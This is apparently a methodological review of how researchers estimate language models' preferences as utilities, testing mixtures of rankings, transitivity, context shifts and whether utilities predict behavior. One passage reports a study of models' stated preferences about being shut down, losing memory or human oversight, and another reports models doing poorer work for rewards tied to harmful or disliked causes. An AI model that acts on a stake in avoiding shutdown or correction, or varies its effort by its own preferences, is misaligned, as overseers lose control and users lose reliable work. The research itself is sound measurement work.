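The mixture model was tested by dividing the pairs into five groups and predicting the choices in each group from a fit to the other four. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

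They also estimated an effective number of components, which gives less weight to components the model rarely uses, so two components with weights of 70% and 30% count as 1.84. Estimates for the 28 combinations of model and task ranged from 1.00 to 4.89, and eight were 1.00. The highest was for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B had 1.00 on moral dilemmas and 3.12 on jokes.

These counts may be inaccurate. Four of the 28 fits did not converge properly. In simulations with five true components, the fit recovered the main one well but was less accurate for the minor ones and underestimated the amount of random picking. Four of the estimates for real models are above 4, close to the limit of 5. The fit is also less reliable when many components are similar or most answers are random.

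The mixture doesn't explain all the violations. In the eight cases with a single component, the choices still broke the strong rule by 1.1 to 7.7 points more than expected, which one Bradley–Terry scale with random picking can't produce. The largest of these violations was for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, and it was also the largest for that task.

A component need not represent a set of values either. When comparing the populations of the 50 cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two components and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities, which seems right, since a city's population is a matter of fact.

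A second study gives less support to mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations represented seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. Using two presentation orders, the researchers obtained 60 sets of 21 choice rates from the token probabilities.

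One ranking matched the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but only 13 sets were compatible with any mixture of rankings. Fewer sets fit a mixture, even though it is more flexible, because it must reproduce the exact choice rates, while a single ranking only has to match the majority for each pair. For example, if A ranks above B in 99% of draws and B above C in 99%, then A must rank above C in at least 98%. A rate of 60% for A over C would still fit the single ranking A-B-C, but no mixture could produce it.

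Thurstonian models with any combination of normal noise are themselves mixtures of rankings, so they can't describe the 47 sets that failed this test either. But the test is strict, and a count of passes and failures doesn't show how large the violations were. The test also kept the two presentation orders separate, so position effects probably caused some failures. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pairs that broke it, in 26 of 30 cases.

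After averaging the 12 sets for each model, Wasson and colleagues found that the choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test after averaging but in none of its 12 separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call the fits after averaging an artifact, because for three of the four models the average ranking matched none of the separate ones. This is a fair objection to averaging sets that violate the tests in different ways. Averaging the two orders is easier to defend because it removes a known bias. In either case, the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted to pooled answers may describe the pool better than the response to any one prompt.

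### A shift without a changed ranking

Mixtures matter for estimates of change because a condition can alter how often a language model uses each ranking without altering the rankings themselves. Suppose the model picks A over B 90% of the time under one ranking and 20% of the time under another. Suppose also that it uses the first ranking 70% of the time with a bare question and 40% of the time with a news article.

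| Pair | First ranking | Second ranking | Bare question (70/30) | News article (40/60) | Apparent change in utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 20% | 69% | 48% | −0.55 |
| B over C | 50% | 98% | 64% | 79% | +0.43 |
| A over C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

In a single-scale fit to the A–B choices, A falls 0.55 units relative to B, or 0.51 when the fit uses all three pairs, even though neither ranking changed. The fit also puts A and B nearly level in the news article, as if the model were almost indifferent, although every answer comes from a ranking with a clear preference.

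The number correctly summarizes average behavior, since the model does pick A less often, but it is wrong as a prediction of individual answers or of what happens when a third condition changes the weights again.

More answers to the A–B question would not reveal the mixture, because one ranking plus noise could also produce a rate of 48%. The other pairs provide some evidence. In the news article, B beats A 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, but B beats C only 79% of the time, which breaks the strong rule. Also, when only the weights change, each pair's rate moves by the same fraction of the gap between its rates under the two rankings. Here the fraction is 30%, so A over B moves by 0.3 × 70 = 21 points, and A over C does not move because the rankings agree on it.

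A researcher can fit a mixture to both conditions, keeping the rankings the same and letting their weights differ. If the mixture predicts held-out pairs better than a single scale whose values can shift freely between conditions, a change of weights is the better description. It also helps to look at each wording separately. If A beats B 90% of the time under some wordings and 20% under others, the ranking depends on the wording, and the researcher can report both rates instead of a misleading average.

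### A formal test of the fit

Makur and Singh developed a test of whether a given Thurstone model could have produced a table of choices. It assumes equal, independent noise and works as follows:

1. Split the answers for each pair into two halves, and fit the utilities to the first half.
2. For each pair in the second half, calculate the squared difference between the observed and predicted choice rates, less the amount expected from sampling noise.
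3. Add up the results to get the test statistic.
4. Simulate many data sets from Thurstone models with random utilities and the same number of comparisons, and calculate the statistic for each.
5. Reject the model if the real statistic is above the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

For a pair with w wins in k second-half trials and a predicted rate F, the contribution is

w(w − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2F × w/k + F².

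If the fit predicts 70% and the item wins 5 trials out of 10, the squared difference is 0.040. Sampling noise accounts for 0.028 of that, so the pair contributes the remaining 0.012. Splitting the data matters because utilities always fit the answers used to estimate them better than they fit new ones.

Makur and Singh applied the test to a chatbot leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. They repeated the random split many times. With small groups of chatbots, about 10% of the splits gave a statistic above the threshold, but with 21 chatbots about 60% did. They suggest that a single scale works for groups of about nine chatbots. This is discouraging for preference studies, which typically have 50 items or more. However, votes from many people may depart from a single scale for different reasons than one language model's choices do.

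The test counts "x against y" and "y against x" as separate comparisons, so a position effect alone can make it reject the model unless the predicted rates include β. The theory also assumes that no choice rate is very close to 0% or 100%, so it does not cover many of the lopsided pairs in these studies.

With enough answers, the test will reject almost any model, so the size of the misfit is more informative than the p-value. Dividing the statistic by the number of comparisons in the sum and taking the square root gives the typical error in the predicted rates. If the change of interest is 20 percentage points, an error of 2 points hardly matters, but an error of 10 points is a problem.

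### Correlated noise and several dimensions

Correlated noise is the smallest departure from the usual model. Thurstone's full law replaces the denominator with √(σx² + σy² − 2ρσxσy), where ρ is the correlation between the two items' noise in a trial. In an example that He and Natenzon retell, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, but readily picks a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one.

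Suppose the bell adds 0.2 units of utility, the plain bicycle and the pony have equal utilities, and every σ is 0.71. If the noise of the two bicycles has a correlation of 0.95, the bicycle with the bell beats the plain one 81% of the time. It beats the pony, whose noise is independent, only 58% of the time, whereas the strong rule would require at least 81%.

Something similar could happen when a language model compares a life saved in Europe with one saved in Latin America. If its reasoning on one trial makes saving lives seem more important, both utilities rise by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. A researcher can't estimate a separate correlation for every pair from the data, but could use one correlation for all items in the same domain. Even then, as Cattelan warns, such models can be numerically difficult to fit.

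Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture can't be distinguished from correlated noise without modeling the correlations explicitly. Majority cycles can help, because a mixture can produce them and correlated normal noise can't. If a cycle reappears in new data after averaging over both orders of each pair, it is evidence against correlated normal noise.

Cycles can also come from a single fixed rule that uses several dimensions. Suppose a model picks the program that saves more people if the difference is at least 20%, and the cheaper program otherwise. Program A saves 100 people for $1 million, B saves 115 for $2 million, and C saves 130 for $3 million. The model picks A over B and B over C because they are cheaper, but C over A because it saves 30% more people. It does so every time, with no noise and no mixture. A researcher who suspects such a rule can vary the cost and the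 number of people separately and estimate the effect of each.

The last alternative is to drop the utilities and report the change in the choice rate for each pair. This needs no assumption about transitivity, but the estimates are less precise because they don't combine information across pairs. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that the strong rule is enough to estimate a whole table of choice rates well from sparse data, while the moderate and weak rules are not. Collecting more answers makes up for the lost precision on a few pairs of special interest, but doing this for all 1,225 pairs takes a very large number of answers.

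### When a single scale is still useful

A single scale can measure a change well even if it fits each condition badly. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 70%, as in the first example. In a second condition, A loses half a unit against both B and C, so it now beats B 63% of the time and C 51%, while B still beats C 60%. No utilities fit either set of rates. But if the researcher fits each set by least squares, the error for each pair is the same in both conditions and cancels when one fit is subtracted from the other. The estimated change in A's utility relative to B's is exactly −0.5.

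It therefore helps to check the change separately from the fit. For each item, the researcher can convert its choice rates against every opponent into z-scores, then subtract the first condition's z-scores from the second's. If A drops by about 0.5 against nearly all of its opponents, "A fell by 0.5 relative to the others" is a good summary. If A drops by 1.5 against half of them and gains 0.5 against the rest, the average change is also −0.5, but none of A's comparisons changed by that amount. In that case, the researcher should report the two groups of opponents separately.

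The errors cancel only if both conditions use the same pairs and the departures from a single scale stay the same. A single scale is more reliable for large differences than for small ones. An error of a tenth of a unit won't reverse the order of two outcomes that are far apart, but it could account for all of a small shift.

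## What an estimated change says about the model

Suppose a shift passes all of these checks. A language model chooses "You receive $1 million" over "100 elephants are saved" in 79% of trials when asked the bare question, but in only 50% when writing a Reddit post. The money's estimated utility has fallen by 0.8 units relative to the elephants and nearly every other item, with a small standard error. The model may value money less in that setting, but there are at least three other explanations. It may have inferred that the user wants a post that Reddit readers will like. It may have taken "you" to mean the user, who will publish the post. Or it may be playing a typical Reddit user and choosing as that character would.

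More choices of the same kind can't separate these explanations, because the Thurstonian formula predicts the same choice rates whether the utilities describe the model, an imagined reader or a character. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers the user expects, but they add that their results hold whatever the cause. That is true of the result that choices depend on context, but showing that a model's values depend on context requires ruling out the other causes.

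### Comparisons that separate the explanations

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the item differently | Replace "you" with "the AI model answering this question" | The shift shrinks |
| It infers what the user wants | Keep the Reddit task, but have the user ask for a post favoring money, or one favoring elephants | The shift follows the request |
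| It is playing a role | Ask it to choose as a typical Reddit user, with no post to write | The role alone produces the shift |
| It values the item differently | Add a choice with consequences in both conditions | The shift survives the other tests, and behavior changes with it |

The researcher also has to test the new wording with the bare question, because it could change the choices there too. If replacing "you" reduces the shift from −0.8 to −0.2, the ambiguity accounted for about 0.6 units. This is a difference between two shifts, so its variance is twice that of a single shift. Detecting an effect of a given size therefore takes twice as many choices in each condition, and there are now four conditions instead of two.

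Models can interpret the same item differently even when its wording seems clear. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 language models labelled the same questions on 15 features, such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be. Their agreement was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher could ask one model for such labels in both conditions and check whether the labels change along with the utilities.

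Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *Value Leakage*. They had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, each model had to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's supposedly random picks had a correlation of 0.82 with its ratings.

GPT-5.5 might have been choosing what was best for the friends, so the researchers also collected ratings of how good each activity would be for the user. The preference ratings usually predicted the picks better. For example, models rarely picked certain controversial activities that they had rated as good for the user but given low preference scores. But the two sets of ratings were so similar that the researchers couldn't rule out the other explanation. A study of preference change would benefit from including items for which the two explanations predict opposite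 choices.

Role-playing is the hardest explanation to separate from a change in values. A model that writes as a Reddit user may also consider what Reddit readers like, so two explanations can be true at once. Telling the model to choose "as yourself" doesn't rule out role-playing, because training has taught it to act as a helpful assistant, which is arguably another role.

### Five methods and fifteen outcomes

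If a utility describes what a model values, different ways of asking should give similar results. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes using five methods, with five repeats of each. The outcomes concerned the model itself, such as being shut down, losing its memory between conversations or being able to leave a distressing interaction.

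One method was the standard forced choice, and in another the model was asked to predict its own upcoming choice. Both gave Thurstonian utilities. In two more, the model was offered points that came with a penalty, and the result was how severe the penalty had to be before the model stopped taking the points. One described the severity in numbers and the other in words. In the fifth, the model was asked directly for an exchange rate between outcomes.

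Hung then split the variation in the scores into parts. Two of them distinguish one model from another. If a model accepts shutdown more readily than other models do under every method, that adds to the first part, which had a variance of 0.0279. If it does so only in forced choices, that adds to the second part, the interaction between model, method and outcome, which had a variance of 0.1963. The interaction's share is

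0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%.

The interaction between model and method accounted for 18.6% of all the variation in the scores, while stable differences between models accounted for 2.7%. Most of what seemed distinctive about a model's preferences therefore changed with the method. The rest of the variation was either random variation between repeats or common to all the models.

Noise alone would produce some apparent interaction, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five methods measured the same preferences. The share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so noise alone can't explain the result.

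The generalizability coefficient measures how well a model's average scores would carry over to new methods. Averaging over five methods divides the interaction by 5, and averaging over 25 answers (five methods with five repeats each) divides the variance between repeats, 0.3279, by 25:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

Roughly speaking, if another researcher used five new methods of the same general kind, the differences between models in the two studies would correlate at about 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.378, while doubling the methods would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 methods.

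These figures depend heavily on which models and methods were in the study. The calculation needs a score in every cell, so Hung had to drop Claude, Llama and Hermes from the original eight models. Claude refused 18% of the questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero for every outcome. More than half of Hermes's answers were malformed. The results may not apply to models that respond like the three that were dropped.

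The five remaining models had similar preferences, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. Even a good method will find little difference between such similar models, which raises the 87.6%. But the methods also disagreed about what the models had in common. Averaged over all eight models, the forced-choice scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical cost method and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung notes that accidentally reversing the verbal scale could explain the negative correlation, but not the one near zero.

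The five methods use different units, so Hung standardized the scores, giving each model's scores the same mean and spread under every method. This creates another problem, because it removes any overall difference in how strongly a model responds and magnifies small differences between outcomes. Gemini, which stayed in the analysis, gave an exchange rate of exactly zero 96% of the time, and standardizing makes its few other answers look like a full set of preferences. Standardizing can't be the whole explanation, because the share stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one model or any one method.

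The projection of 38 methods assumes that new ones would agree with each other as poorly as these five do. But some of the five were near-duplicates. Forced choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and the two cost methods correlated at 0.86. Finding out why the other methods disagree would probably be more useful than adding 33 more.

Agreement also varied between outcomes. In separate analyses of each outcome, the coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight and zero for four others, including deletion of the model's weights and loss of memory. A coefficient of zero means that the methods found no consistent difference between models, not that the models were indifferent to these outcomes.

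### When methods disagree about a preference but agree about a change

Two bathroom scales can disagree about a person's weight but agree that the person has lost two kilograms. In the same way, a method can favor certain items without distorting an estimate of change, provided it favors them equally in both conditions. Suppose two methods with comparable units gave these results:

| Method | A − B, first condition | A − B, second condition | Change |
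|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Accepting a cost | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The methods give different answers about whether the model prefers A or B, but they all show that A lost half a unit relative to B. Hung's result therefore doesn't invalidate a change measured with one method, but it doesn't support one either, because Hung used only one deployment context and so measured no changes between contexts.

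The bias cancels only if it stays the same in both conditions. If a news article makes the model more reluctant to answer forced-choice questions but has no effect on the other method, the two methods will show different changes. Trhlik and colleagues' results with and without reasoning suggest that the answer format can affect the size of a shift. Using at least two dissimilar methods in both conditions and comparing the shifts would test this directly. A study that uses only forced choice can show that forced-choice utilities changed, but showing that the model's values changed requires further evidence.

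Agreement between two methods can also depend on whether the model has to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 language models endorsed with their choices in specific situations. Letting the models abstain or stay neutral when stating their values substantially improved the match with their forced choices, because this excluded weak preferences. When the models could also abstain in the specific situations, many stayed neutral and the correlation fell to about zero or below. So some forced choices may reflect preferences that the model wouldn't express if it could abstain. A researcher can test whether a shift depends on these choices by repeating the questions in both conditions with "no preference" as an option.

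### Do higher-utility rewards produce better work?

A stated preference is an answer to a question about what one would prefer, while a revealed preference is inferred from a choice with consequences. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly measuring stated preferences, which leaves open whether the utilities predict anything a model does.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) tested this with the 28 fits mentioned earlier, which covered seven language models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fits predicted held-out choices with 88.9% to 100% accuracy.

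Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own utilities, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the rewards. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

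| First version | Second version | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility reward | Low-utility reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause as the reward | No reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-utility rewards made no detectable difference overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. If we treat the judges' choices as Thurstonian comparisons of quality, the effort instruction improved the work by about 0.73 units. The upper end of the interval for high-utility rewards corresponds to 0.09 units, about an eighth as much. The null result is informative because the experiment could easily have detected an effect half as large as the effort instruction's.

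The models also had room to improve, since the effort instruction clearly improved their work over the ordinary prompt in the effort test. Yet their work for high-utility rewards was no better than their work under that ordinary prompt. Larger gaps in utility between the two rewards didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

In a forum discussion of the study, *do llms have desires* (2026), one reader objected that the models could probably tell the rewards were fake. The reply was that harmful causes in the same prompts did affect the work, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. These observations show that the models took account of the stated reward, but not that they expected anyone to deliver it. A model might write a worse essay for a bioweapons program because it learned in training to avoid anything connected with bioweapons, whether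 or not it believes the program exists.

The same post mentions a possible exception. For the largest utility gaps, high-utility rewards won significantly more often, but only in the policy domain, apparently because the models did worse work for policies they disliked. Utilities might therefore predict reluctance better than enthusiasm. The evidence is weak because it is one data point chosen after the fact, but the idea would be easy to test by comparing low-utility rewards with no reward.

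### Choices that the utilities do predict

Quality of work is a demanding test, because developers train language models to do good work whoever benefits. Advice is another test. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ranked 72 potential donation recipients by the preferences of five models. In separate conversations, the models advised users on which of two recipients to support. Rankings based on this advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference rankings. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

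Preferences had much less effect when models answered reading questions to win money for a recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear difference. Longer tasks with tools showed no effect, but that test was too small to detect a modest one. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may override preferences during tasks, or that the preferences may be learned associations too shallow to affect much behavior. If training does override them, the same preferences might affect behavior more in a model with weaker helpfulness training.

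The close match for donation advice is limited evidence that preferences can influence behavior, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are similar questions. The random picks in the study by Betley and colleagues are better evidence, since the user had asked the models to ignore their preferences. Betley and colleagues also found that giving GPT-5.5 a coin to flip reduced the correlation between its picks and its ratings from 0.82 to 0.14, so even a strong influence can nearly disappear when the model has a simple procedure to follow.

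Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities are useful beyond A-or-B questions. But the fire is hypothetical, so the test compares two kinds of stated preference. A famous painting might also win in both formats because it comes up most often in the training data. The share of answers that name the most famous painting would be a useful baseline.

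In *AI Revealed Preferences*, published in August 2026, the models had to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, they chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. They generally picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. In another experiment, they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

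These choices are closer to behavior than answers about hypothetical worlds, but their cause is still uncertain. A model might avoid sorting 160 words because it predicts that it would make mistakes, in which case its choice reflects its ability. The researchers also stopped the models after 300 tokens on professional tasks, although the models weren't told this before choosing. Because the items were tasks, the study didn't test whether a model would act on a preference between two countries or two policies.

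Another reason for caution is that estimated preferences can depend on the kind of choice used to estimate them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from simple preference questions and then from the models' moves in strategic games. The estimates from the questions were higher for both.

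### Values or summaries of answers

Mazeika and colleagues argue that utilities describe real values. A few hundred numbers predict thousands of new choices, and larger models are also more consistent in other ways. For example, the utility they give to a gamble is closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. The researchers also trained simple linear predictors to estimate utilities from a model's internal activity as it processed a description of an outcome. In larger models, these predictors were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities.

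On the other view, a utility is a compact summary of answers to one type of question. Any sufficiently regular set of answers will produce a good fit, including answers that reflect a role or a guess about what the user wants. The internal evidence doesn't settle which view is right, because a predictor can use information in the model's activity that the model itself never uses to make decisions. To show that the model uses this information, a researcher would have to alter that activity and see whether the model's behavior changes. The dependence on context, the signs that one model has several rankings and the failure of high-utility rewards all fit this second view more easily.

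The two sides partly mean different things by "values". The donation advice and the random picks are good evidence that models have values, if a value is any stable tendency that affects several kinds of choice. If a value must also motivate effort, the writing experiment is evidence against models having them, at least for the outcomes and models tested. *do llms have desires* goes further and proposes assuming that language models have no desires until someone shows otherwise. That is a reasonable starting point for the utilities in the writing experiment, but too broad for preferences between tasks, which the experiment didn't test.

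In a study of change, it is safer to treat utilities as summaries of answers at first, then test how well they predict behavior. None of these experiments tested whether behavior changes to match when utilities shift between two conditions. Donation advice would be a good first test. A researcher could measure one model's utilities for 50 charities, once with the bare question and once with the question inside a Reddit post, then ask for donation advice in both settings. If the charities that gained utility were also recommended more often, the shift would describe more than the answers used to estimate it.

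### What to report

A report of a preference change should state:

- the exact model version, the dates, both full prompts, the answer format and the temperature;
- the items, the pairs and the number of choices in each condition;
- each shift with its anchor, unit and confidence interval, along with the choice rates before and after;
- any change in scale, position effects or refusals;
- the change found when rerunning the baseline and when paraphrasing the prompts;
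- how well the model predicts held-out choice rates, and whether each item moved by a similar amount against most of its opponents;
- which other explanations the researchers tested, and how;
- whether a second method or any measure of behavior showed the same change.
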